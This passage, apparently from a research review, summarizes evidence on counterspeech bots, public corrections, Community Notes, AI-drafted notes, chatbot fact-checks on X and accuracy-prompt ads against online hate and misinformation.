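Hemphill and colleagues' description of these results differs from their model's estimates in several places. They report that only Appreciate, Confront and Meme significantly changed the number of insults, but the estimates also show a significant decrease with Compromise and a significant increase with Smooth. They advise moderators against Compromise and call Smooth promising, based on the model for the share of insults, in which the two effects are reversed. They also describe Apologize as consistently harmful, but its effect on the number of insults was close to zero.

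Appreciate is the only strategy that lowers both measures, and it does so only for people who already insult others often. In the count model, the benefit begins when a person's earlier share of insults is about 5.3%. With seven strategies, several outcomes and only 269 users who received this kind of reply, one strategy could easily come out ahead by chance. Hemphill and colleagues say they did not aim to test hypotheses about individual strategies, so the result is best treated as an idea to test in another experiment.

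Detection errors may also have hidden a real effect. In a test where half the comments were insults, the classifier found 60% of the insults and wrongly flagged 8% of the other comments. Insults are far rarer on Reddit as a whole, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged comments there. The team added a rule that the comment had to aim an insulting word at "you", but some people surely still received a plea for civility after saying nothing rude. The team also used this error-prone classifier to count later insults.

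### Reminding people of norms

An earlier Reddit intervention seemed more successful. *Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) tested a bot that replied to personal attacks in two communities, one for men's rights and one for awkward questions. The bot assembled its replies from ready-made fragments and posted them three to six minutes after the attack. Each reply expressed disapproval of the language on behalf of fellow users, appealed to general values such as respect, or asked for empathy with the person under attack.

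The team compared 454 users who received a reply with 437 users from other communities who did not. It measured what share of their comments contained a personal attack over the 60 days before and after.

| Reply | Users | Before | After | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% | −0.7 points |
| Appeal to values | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% | −0.8 points |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.6 points |
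| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% | |

All three changes were significant, and they did not differ significantly from one another. They were large, at roughly a quarter to a third of the starting rates, and covered two months, much longer than most follow-ups in this field.

But this was a quasi-experiment, and its design favored the bot. The bot replied straight after an attack, when a user was probably angrier than usual and likely to calm down anyway. For control users, the team chose a random moment to separate the before and after periods. These users also had to have made at least one attack before that moment, which should remove part of the bias, but the attack wasn't necessarily recent. A reduction of 0.7 percentage points is about one fewer attack per 140 comments, so one evening of unusually frequent attacks before the reply could account for it.

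Bilewicz and colleagues also kept only people who commented at least as often after the dividing line as before it, so a drop in commenting cannot explain the result. But this filter also removed everyone whom the bot annoyed or intimidated into commenting less, so the study cannot show whether the silence seen in the first Twitter experiment occurred here. The team compared the men's rights community with similar ones that the bot had not visited and reports that this supported the main result.

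### Replies that ordinary users write

Researchers wrote all the replies in these trials and tested only a few kinds. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 130,000 German Twitter discussions from 2015 to 2018 to see what happens after replies that people write themselves. Refugee policy dominated much of the debate in those years, and two organized groups took part, one opposed to immigration and the other formed to counter the first.

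For individual exchanges, the team looked at cases where one user tweeted, another replied and the first tweeted again. It matched exchanges that had similar language in the first tweet and similar user and discussion features, but different kinds of reply. It also studied how whole discussions developed and how the tone changed from day to day.

Simple opinions stated without insults did best, with less hate following at all three levels even when the commenter gave no supporting facts. Sarcasm also tended to be followed by less hate, especially within discussions. Constructive comments, which included facts and honest questions, were followed by less toxic language but more speech resembling that of the organized groups. These associations mostly lasted no longer than the next tweet or the same day.

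The findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide because no one assigned the replies at random. People may choose to answer calmly when an argument already looks likely to cool down, and matching can correct only for what the researchers measured. People in these discussions rarely appealed to empathy, the reply with the best experimental support, so Lasser and colleagues had too few examples to judge its effect.

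On German Twitter, mentions of a social group tended to be followed by more hate, whether the group was the writer's own or someone else's, and even when the mention was inclusive. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which Siegel and Badaan appealed to a shared religion and Gennaro and colleagues named the insulted minority. But most of the group references on German Twitter came from people in the middle of a political argument, and a single courteous message from an outsider may work differently. In the Gennaro experiment, replies that named a minority did not attract more abuse than the disapproval reply.

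The results for humor also vary with the setting. Animal pictures had no reliable effect on xenophobic tweets. After receiving memes on Reddit, frequent offenders posted more insults, but insults made up a smaller share of their comments. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, review 25 kinds of reply and find similarly mixed evidence. They cite a study of the same two German groups in which gentle humor eased tension, while humor that humiliated people made them more resistant to change. A sarcastic remark that answers what someone has said also differs from a stock picture with a message to stop tweeting, so "humor" is probably too broad a category to test.

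Open hostility may drive people away without changing their minds. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024), an observational study, found that polite counterspeech had little or no effect on whether users stayed in hateful communities, while hostile replies made them about 10% more likely to leave. The researchers do not recommend hostility, because it makes discussions nastier and people who leave may move to more extreme forums where nobody objects.

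### Effects on onlookers

Most people who see a hateful post and the reply to it write nothing. Counterspeech could be worthwhile for its effect on them even if it never changed the author, and Gennaro and colleagues provide some of the best field evidence on that effect. Over four weeks, the average xenophobic tweet received 1.98 likes in the control group, 1.50 after a disapproving reply and 0.91 after a perspective reply.

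Deleted tweets count as having no likes, but that seems to explain only a small part of the fall in likes. Among tweets that stayed up, the averages work out at about 2.1 likes in the control group and half that, 1.0, in the perspective groups. Deletions could explain much more only if most of the tweets deleted because of a reply would have been unusually popular.

The estimate is still imprecise, because a few popular tweets account for much of the average. The fall in likes is no longer significant after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.08), though the team got similar results when it reduced the influence of extreme cases. Retweets fell from 0.28 to 0.14 after a perspective reply and to 0.10 after disapproval, but neither change was significant. It is also unclear how much the wording mattered, since onlookers may have held back simply because someone had replied. The team did not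 send a neutral reply for comparison, partly because it worried that any engagement might make the hateful tweet more visible.

Fewer likes can limit how far hate travels. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nigerian trial of celebrity videos. Even people who had not been sent the videos reposted less hate from accounts whose audiences had been sent them, though the people assigned to receive the videos also posted less overall.

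It is less clear whether a reply encourages onlookers to speak up. *Echoes of Norms* tested a chatbot that answered hate speech in eight styles in front of people who opposed such speech but usually stayed silent. The chatbot made some of them more willing to join in, while others felt that it had already done the job for them. Poor replies either discouraged people or annoyed them into stepping in. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions rather than conduct on a real platform, but it suggests that if a bot always objects first, fewer people may feel that they need to.

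Some replies may even turn onlookers against the group they are meant to defend. Schirch and colleagues describe a study in which replies defending Chinese and transgender people risked a "boomerang effect", making readers who already held negative stereotypes more hostile. They also report that when journalists answered rude comments politely and factually, readers became more willing to join the discussion, while sarcastic answers damaged the journalists' credibility. Sarcasm may therefore calm an argument, as it seemed to on German Twitter, but also make readers respect the person using it less.

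## Public replies and notes that correct false posts

Someone who corrects a false post can link to evidence, which is harder to do when objecting to an insult. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, tested on Twitter whether such corrections make users who have shared a debunked story more careful about what they share next. Users retweeted slightly lower-quality news for a day after being corrected.

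### What corrected users shared next

Mosleh and colleagues identified 2,000 users who had tweeted one of 11 false political stories debunked by the fact-checking site Snopes. One story claimed that Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other country. About three quarters of the users were conservative, and hired raters judged that most had shared the story without criticizing it.

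The corrections came from bot accounts that looked like real people, each at least three months old and with at least 1,000 followers. The corrections were mild, and a typical one expressed uncertainty about the article, mentioned that Snopes had called the headline false and linked to the evidence.

The study used a "stepped wedge" design, in which everyone is assigned to get the message at a randomly chosen time. On any given day, Mosleh and colleagues could compare users who had just received a correction with users who had not yet received one, so a big news event would affect both groups alike. They used an intention-to-treat analysis, so the corrected group includes 132 users who could not receive the reply because their accounts were suspended or protected.

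MIT News reported in *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* that in the 24 hours after a correction, the quality of the news sources that users retweeted fell by 1 to 1.4%. The partisan slant of their retweets rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of the language rose by about 3%. These changes are too small to notice in a single user's feed, but all three are in the wrong direction for a campaign meant to improve what people share.

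The tweets that users wrote themselves did not get worse. Users shared more rated links in original tweets (9,289) than in retweets (7,215), so a lack of data does not explain the difference. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT News that people take some time to write a tweet but retweet almost without thinking, so whatever is on their mind influences retweets more. The team had expected a correction to make people think about accuracy, but Rand thinks a public correction instead makes them think about their social situation, such as how embarrassing it is to be contradicted in front of others.

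The effects were slightly larger when the correcting account appeared to share the user's politics, so dislike of the other party does not explain the result. This is the reverse of what Munger found with slurs, where only a sender from the offender's own group succeeded. Perhaps people are more embarrassed when their own side corrects them.

However, the experiment did not measure attention or embarrassment, and anger would produce much the same pattern, since annoyed users can retweet partisan attacks as quickly as distracted users can. Both explanations suggest that being corrected in front of others is part of the problem, which is one reason to test private messages about accuracy instead.

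### Belief in the false story

An older and better-known claim is that a correction can strengthen people's belief in the falsehood. Mosleh and colleagues did not test this, because they measured what users shared next, not whether users still believed the story. A user could accept that the story was false but feel humiliated and retweet something worse soon afterwards.

Research has mostly not supported the claim that corrections strengthen false beliefs. When the Twitter experiment came out, Nieman Lab wrote, in an article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, that researchers had found little evidence of such a backfire, though debate continued. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites meta-analyses and experiments in several countries in which corrections reduced belief in false claims. Even *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues),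 by the four researchers who ran the Twitter experiment, says that corrections between users can help fix inaccurate beliefs.

Survey experiments give more support to a different worry, that corrections affect belief in other stories. Wack and Warren describe one in which warning labels on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate. In others, fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. These experiments measured what people said they believed, whereas the Twitter experiment recorded what users did.

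### What a note does to the post

Community Notes on X show corrections to a post's readers, even if its author ignores them. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The team compared each of these with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had grown in the same way until the note appeared. The difference afterwards is the note's estimated effect.

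After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than they would have without it. Readers therefore kept seeing the posts but became much less willing to endorse them in public. The chains of reposts also shortened by more than the drop in reposts alone would explain, which suggests that notes influence strangers more than the author's own followers.

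Notes cut further reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts and by 41.8% on left-leaning ones, even though Republicans are less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful.

In a 2024 study of notes, Chuai and colleagues found a larger average effect, a 62.0% drop in reposts between 1 and 12 hours after display. Most of the difference comes from the period they covered. The effect they measured grew from about 25% just after the public launch in October 2022 to about 70% by mid-2024, and their estimates for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied range from 45.6% to 55.2%. The two teams used different methods and got similar results for the same months, which makes both results more credible.

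### The cost of delay

Most of the damage is done before the note appears. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes prevented only 11.6% of reposts. This overall reduction is the reduction after the note multiplied by the share of reposts that were still to come, so dividing the first by the second gives that share:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's whole life | Share of reposts still to come |
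|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| All posts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |

Even for the fastest quarter of notes, half the reposts had already happened by the time the note appeared. The slowest quarter had almost no benefit and may have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped reading, since views grew 13.6% faster than expected and replies 27.0% faster. These comparisons are less reliable than the averages because posts that get quick notes may differ from posts that get slow ones.

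Chuai and colleagues found that the median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Within about 6 hours, posts that received a note had typically collected half the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours. X displayed only 10.1% of proposed notes, because most never gained agreement from raters who usually disagree. The estimates above cover only posts with displayed notes, so they provide little evidence of how well the system limits misinformation on X as a whole.

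### What a note does to the author

Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note on a post raises the odds of its author deleting it by 103.4%. If 9.8% of authors would otherwise delete, as in their group of posts without a displayed note, the rate would rise to about 18%. This 8-percentage-point rise is similar to the effect of empathy messages on hateful tweets in the first experiment by Hangartner and colleagues.

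As with hateful tweets, deleting a post does not mean that its author has changed. Chuai and colleagues (2026) followed authors for four weeks after they first received a note and found that their number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). Misleading posts, counted over the four days before and after the note, rose by an estimated 3.8% (interval −0.7% to +8.4%).

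These intervals are narrow enough to make even a 1% fall in misleading posts over those four days look unlikely. Authors who deleted the corrected post did not change their later posting any more than authors who left it up.

The results were worse for the quarter of authors whose earlier posts had been the most misleading. They posted 10.2% more after their first note, and this result remained significant after the team adjusted for testing 14 characteristics. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3% over four weeks, but that increase was no longer significant after a similar adjustment. Their misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic rose by 11.9%, which did remain significant. Chuai and colleagues suggest that these authors may have moved to subjects that attract less fact-checking, but their data can't establish this.

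The share of posts that were misleading did not change significantly in this group, so the authors seem to have posted more of everything.

Mosleh and colleagues found that corrections did harm only in retweets, with no change in original posts. The later study counted only original posts, so it could not have detected that backfire and is not a second demonstration of it. Both studies found that a correction makes no difference to original posts on average.

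A note may still limit an author's influence without changing the author's habits. In an exploratory analysis, Chuai and colleagues found that corrected authors received fewer reposts and replies per post during the following week. If this finding holds up, readers learn something about the author from the note.

### Notes written by AI

X has turned to software to address the main weaknesses of Community Notes, which are delay and low coverage. Since September 2025, contributors have been able to build bots that draft notes, which people then rate as usual. In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot, Grok, drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

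The bots' share of notes has grown quickly. Eight bots were writing about 10% of notes by November 2025, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that AI writers' share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January 2026. A later Indicator headline put their share of all notes at 50%.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test of one such writer, a language model that searched the web and X before drafting each note. The results were mixed:

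| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful, and so displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Median time to reach helpful status | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours |

The AI notes were less likely to be displayed than human notes, but raters also rejected them less often. The rest were not classified as either helpful or unhelpful. One reason is that AI writers had to submit their notes later than people did, so the notes collected fewer ratings, and X's algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings. The lower success rate may therefore reflect timing more than quality. The AI writer still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers, presumably because a small number of skilled people write many of the notes that succeed.

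X is more positive about the effect on speed. Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, present X's system and conclude that AI writers improve speed, make better use of raters' time and increase the number of helpful notes. Both findings could be true, because one concerns a single writer and the other a system that X has since developed further.

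If delay alone explains the differences in Slaughter and colleagues' data, a system fast enough to attach a note in the first 12 hours instead of on the second day would raise the share of reposts the note prevents from about 4% to about 25%. But the field test measured how raters judged the AI notes, not how readers responded to them, so it does not show that an AI note reduces reposts as much as a human one.

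Human rating also doesn't stop every false note from spreading. In October 2025, someone proposed a note wrongly claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X's system never approved the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of the draft spread and that Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet, since deleted. A system that produces many more drafts will create more chances for this to happen, regardless of who wrote this one.

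### Fact-checks that users request from a chatbot

Users on X can also tag Grok, or the bot of the AI search company Perplexity, under a post to ask whether the post is true, and the bot answers in the thread. Unlike the replies in the experiments, these answers are given because someone asked for them, usually someone other than the post's author.

Wack and Warren cite an updated count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. Their own 10% sample of requests to Grok that used phrases such as "is this true" contained 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, which implies about 8,000 a day for those phrases alone. A language model classed about a quarter of these as rhetorical or as containing no question.

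Most people seem to ask Grok for something only once. In a sample of 169,137 exchanges from its first three months on X, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) found that 76.8% of users made only one request of any kind, and that 17.8% of requests were to check a claim.

Grok is much faster than Community Notes and covers far more posts. Its median response time in early 2026 was 59 seconds. Among the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren analyzed, only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

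Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but X's rules don't allow such notes to be displayed.

The disadvantage of a requested fact-check is that it reaches few people and mostly informs the person who requested it. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, whereas posts with notes in Slaughter and colleagues' study averaged 2.7 million views. A few viral posts inflate that average, but the difference is still very large.

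#### How accurate the answers are

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren describe a later version with 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

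An agreement rate of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers are wrong, because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another almost as often, and a verdict of "mixed" counts as disagreeing with "false" even though the two may be close. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, but they directly contradicted each other, with one rating a post true and the other false, in only 13.6% of cases. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

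Grok's fact-checks are likely to be least accurate when demand for them is highest. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes problems during a conflict in which fake footage of strikes and recycled war videos flooded social media. Many of Grok's answers would also be hard for users to check. According to Wack and Warren, only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

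#### Belief in surveys, behavior on X

The evidence that these answers change minds comes from surveys. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from language models made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew the answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Users on X always know which bot is answering, and those who ask Grok lean Republican while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic.

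In an earlier and less encouraging experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that showing people a language model's assessments of political headlines could make them worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). The model was less capable than today's, but the risk remains whenever people trust a wrong answer.

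*AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans engagement* (2025), on the LSE USAPP blog, describes an experiment that came closer to measuring behavior. It gave 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed where they could interact with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. AI fact-checks seemed the most promising way to reduce engagement. But participants in a simulation have no followers to impress and nobody to embarrass them, pressures that may have caused the backfire on Twitter.

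Evidence from X itself is much more limited. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted Grok's answers, and Bobek and colleagues did not measure how users perceived or trusted them. Neither study tracked the users whose posts were questioned. When Grok replies that a post is false, it publicly corrects the user who wrote it, much like the replies that Mosleh and colleagues sent. That user might react the same way, or might find the correction less humiliating because it comes from a machine.

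Grok may draw volunteers away from writing and rating Community Notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok joined X in March 2025 to project later Community Notes activity. Indicator reports that requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below that projection in the following three months. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that individual posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to receive a helpful note. If Grok does draw volunteers away, users would lose corrections that roughly halve a post's further reposts and get answers that few people besides the asker see.

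## Accuracy reminders and preventive messages sent privately or as ads

To correct a false post, someone has to find it and check it, and correcting people in public can make them share slightly lower-quality news for a day. A general reminder to think about accuracy avoids both problems because the sender doesn't need to know which stories are false and doesn't accuse anyone. But a reminder can only work if people share false stories partly because they aren't thinking about whether the stories are true.

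### Sharing without thinking about truth

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found a wide gap between what people believe and what they would share. They showed about 1,000 Americans 36 actual headlines, half of them false, and asked one group whether each headline was accurate and another whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated 18.2% of the false headlines that suited their politics as accurate, while the second would consider sharing 37.4% of them. Yet when asked how important it was to share only accurate content, people most often answered "extremely important".

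Pennycook and colleagues favor inattention as the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who shares a false story gains 2 points of satisfaction from pleasing her followers and loses 3 from spreading a falsehood. If she considers both, the total is −1 and she doesn't share it. But if her feed keeps her mind on her followers, she counts only the 2 points and shares it. A reminder about accuracy would lead her to consider the 3-point loss too, without changing her values.

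In survey experiments, people who first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline became less willing to share false headlines but stayed just as willing to share true ones. Rating how funny a headline was had no such effect. This is evidence against the idea that people share falsehoods knowingly because they care more about their party than about truth, since an accuracy reminder should then make no difference. The reminder worked best on the headlines that people found least believable, so it probably does little about falsehoods that people sincerely believe.

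In another survey, participants judged each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. Based on how this changed their choices, the team attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to a willingness to share known falsehoods. The difference between inattention and mistaken belief was not statistically significant. Some of the 51% may also reflect embarrassment, since people who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may not want to admit they would share it.

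### A private question on Twitter

Pennycook and colleagues then tried the reminder on 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Each user received a private message asking how accurate a single non-political headline was. The team did not expect most people to answer, so it wrote the message's top line to bring accuracy to mind on its own.

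The team randomized the date of each message, using the same stepped-wedge design as the experiment on public corrections. They measured the average trustworthiness of the news sites that users linked to in the 24 hours after the message, using fact-checkers' scale from 0 to 1.

After the message, the average quality of the news sources users shared rose by 4.8% on days when they would have tweeted, or by 2.1% when days without tweets are included. Their average score before the experiment was 0.34, so a 4.8% rise is about 0.016 points. The gap between Breitbart (0.16) and Fox News (0.39) is 14 times as large.

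The paper also reports that users became 2.8 times as discerning, measured as the number of mainstream links they shared minus the number of links to false or highly partisan sites. The multiple is large because users started out sharing almost as many links to false or highly partisan sites as to mainstream ones. The difference grew by 0.059 links per user per day, or about one link every 17 days if the effect lasted that long.

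The improvement appeared only in retweets without a comment, which fits the idea that people share these with little thought. The harm from public corrections also appeared only in retweets. The private message differed from those corrections in two ways: it was private, and it asked about an unrelated headline instead of criticizing something the user had posted. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear whether privacy explains the opposite results.

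The result held up well, with 82% of 192 variations of the analysis showing a significant improvement. But the researchers did not send anyone a private message on another subject, so they can't rule out that any message from a stranger would have had some effect. All the users had also followed one of the researchers' accounts back, so they may have been more receptive to its messages than most people would be.

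### Accuracy ads on Facebook and Twitter

A platform can easily show ads to millions of people, but it is unlikely to send them private messages from strangers. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes two large tests. Researchers at Meta ran one in early 2023 on 33 million Facebook users in the United States. Over three weeks, accuracy messages replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads for each person in the treatment group. Some people saw tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others saw a nine-second video or a mixture of messages.

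The main outcome was whether a person shared any misinformation in the hour after the first ad. Posts counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's classifier had flagged them. The control group saw an ordinary ad in the same slot, so the hour began at a comparable moment for everyone.

| Users | Shared misinformation, control | Shared misinformation, accuracy ad | Relative fall | Users per sharer prevented |
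|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2125% | 0.2087% | 1.8% | 26,000 |
| Had shared misinformation in the week before | 2.19% | 2.13% | 2.6% | 1,750 |
| Had not | 0.0765% | 0.0762% | 0.3% (not significant) | – |

Sharing of other posts did not fall significantly, which matters to a platform that earns money from user activity. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* similarly reports that accuracy prompts in a simulated feed improved the news people shared without reducing their sharing of social posts.

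The Facebook effect was too brief or too small to detect over the full three weeks. Lin and Pennycook conclude that people need frequent reminders. Between October 2021 and April 2022, an academic team tested this approach on Twitter, showing users about three accuracy ads a day for 8 to 22 days. The three experiments covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. Sharing of such content fell by 3.7% in the treatment group. Only about 60% of that group saw any of the ads, which implies a fall of 6.3% among those who did.

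A fourth experiment, on 81,290 less active users who had not shared low-quality news recently, found no benefit. The estimate was a rise of 1.6%, which could easily be due to chance. Pooling all four experiments gives a fall of 0.8%, which is not significant either. Separating the groups makes sense because a reminder cannot stop people from sharing something they were not going to share, and the Facebook data show the same pattern. But the researchers chose how to combine the experiments after collecting all the data.

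Two other choices make the Twitter result look stronger than it is. In one experiment, on people involved in Canada's 2022 trucker protest, the main outcome was the number of protest hashtags they shared, which are not false claims. Counting links to low-quality sites instead reduces the combined effect from 3.7% to 2.4%, which is still significant. The share of retweets that linked to low-quality sites, a preregistered outcome, fell by only 0.02 percentage points, which is not significant. That share shows whether a feed has become more reliable, though Lin and Pennycook consider the number of low-quality posts a more direct measure.

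### What the Facebook effect adds up to

Lin and Pennycook argue that effects this small can still matter when millions of people see the ads, and their Facebook data allow a rough test of that claim.

Of the 16,505,458 people in the treatment group, 34,456 shared misinformation in the hour after their first ad. That is about 620 fewer than the 35,080 or so expected at the control group's rate (95% confidence interval about 120 to 1,140). Some people shared more than one such post, and the model for the number of posts implies about 790 fewer posts.

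Over the three weeks, the control group shared an average of 0.49 misinformation posts per person. At that rate, the treatment group would have shared 8.1 million posts without the ads, so the 790 posts avoided after the first ad are about 0.01% of the total. Even if each of the 3.2 ads had worked as well as the first, the campaign would have prevented only about 2,500 posts, or 0.03%. The researchers could not detect an effect over the whole period, which is unsurprising given how small it would have been.

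The benefit of running these messages at scale therefore depends more on how often the effect can be renewed than on the size of the audience. If Facebook could sustain the first hour's 2% reduction for three weeks, it would prevent about 160,000 posts from this group. That would be worthwhile for a harmless message, but it would mean reminding people almost every time they open the app. Showing the ads only to the 6% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before would have achieved almost the same result at a much lower cost, because nearly all of the 620 people were among them.

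These figures don't include indirect effects. When one person doesn't share a false story, their followers don't see it from them and can't pass it on. Pennycook and colleagues found in computer simulations that this could substantially multiply the effect of a reminder, but neither they nor Lin and Pennycook measured it on a real platform.

Frequent reminders may also stop working as people learn to ignore them. The Twitter team rotated 50 different videos to prevent this and found no sign that the effect weakened as the campaigns went on. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* reports that a variety of prompts worked in a survey experiment, so a platform would have plenty to choose from.

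That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the confidence interval allows the effect to shrink by up to 0.002 a day on a logarithmic scale, where the whole effect was 0.038. At that rate, two fifths of the effect would be gone after 8 days and all of it after 22. No campaign lasted longer than that, but a platform would have to run its reminders for months or years.

### Celebrity videos against ethnic hate in Nigeria

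Jahani and colleagues ran a much longer campaign, this time against hate. For 20 weeks from late November 2023, they paid X to show a 42-second video to Nigerian users who had posted, reposted or liked ethnic hate. In the video, musicians, actors and a comedian from several ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting hate about one another and warned that such posts contribute to violence. Like the endorsed religious message that worked in Siegel and Badaan's study, the video relied on the standing of admired people, but it did not respond to a particular post by the viewer.

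The analysis covers 73,136 users. To test whether the effect spread from person to person, the team grouped users who often mentioned or reposted one another, then randomly assigned each group to treatment or control. It then switched each individual's assignment with 18% probability. As a result, some people not assigned to see the video had mostly treated contacts, and some assigned to see it had mostly untreated ones.

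Hate posts, including reposts, fell by 2.5% in the treatment group (p = 0.03). X showed the ad to only 45.8% of that group, which implies a fall of about 5.5% among the users it reached. Those users saw it an average of 52 times. Before the campaign, the average user posted or reposted 3.9 hateful items a month, so a 5.5% fall is about one fewer every five months.

The campaign may have reduced posting in general more than hate in particular. Total posts fell by 4.6%, more than hate did. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team added one to every count before taking logarithms, which understates percentage changes in rare behavior such as posting hate. Still, the figures give little reason to think that hate made up a smaller share of what people posted. The reduction in hate was also clearer among users whose earlier posts contained relatively little of it (3.2%) than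 among those whose posts contained more (1.9%, not significant).

#### Did the effect spread and last?

The team found no significant effect on untreated users whose contacts were mostly treated. This may be because few of the relevant contacts were in the experiment. Participants made up only 3.4% of the accounts that other participants reposted.

The team also looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants often reposted. Participants reposted an account's hateful posts between 0.5% and 5.4% less for each extra percentage point of its audience that was in the treatment group. People outside the experiment also seemed to repost them less, but that result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). When the team measured each account's audience by giving more weight to reposts of more hateful content, both reductions shrank to under 1% and neither was significant.

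Jahani and colleagues write that the campaign cut hate reposts by over 50% for the most exposed accounts. They assume that the effect grows in proportion to the share of an account's audience that was treated, so this figure is much less certain than the direct effect on participants. They suspect that X's algorithm showed the accounts' posts to fewer people once participants stopped reposting them, but they could not observe the algorithm.

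They also report that about 75% of the reduction in hate persisted for four months after the ads stopped. If so, it would be one of the longest-lasting effects in this field. But the team based this figure on how far any change in a user's posting during the campaign, whatever its cause, carried over into the following months, rather than on a comparison of the treatment and control groups after the campaign. Someone who lost interest in X that winter probably also posted little in the summer, but that is weak evidence of how long people remember a video. The 75% figure therefore depends on the assumption that changes caused by the ads last as long as other changes.

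#### Cost

The campaign cost about $7,500 a month. Jahani and colleagues estimate that it cost 71% less than ordinary moderation for each percentage point of hate reduced. But the campaign's percentage covers hate from fewer than 40,000 people, while their estimate for moderation spreads its cost over all of X's roughly 3 million users in Nigeria. As a rough estimate, a 2.5% reduction from the treatment group's average of 3.9 hateful items per person a month means about 3,800 fewer items a month, at about $2 each.

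Ads seem to be a poor way to get people to do something new. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed ads to X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation, asking them to follow a health institution or a health influencer instead. The experiment covered 28,582 users. Ads that combined an appeal to independence with a well-known institution drew the most clicks, but so few people clicked any ad that the team judged the approach not cost-effective.

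### What people say they would share

Two large trials in Africa measured only what people said they would share. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, recruited people through Facebook ads and paid them about $0.50 in phone credit to talk to a chatbot on Messenger. The chatbot showed them true and false posts about COVID-19 and asked whether they wanted to share each one publicly or privately.

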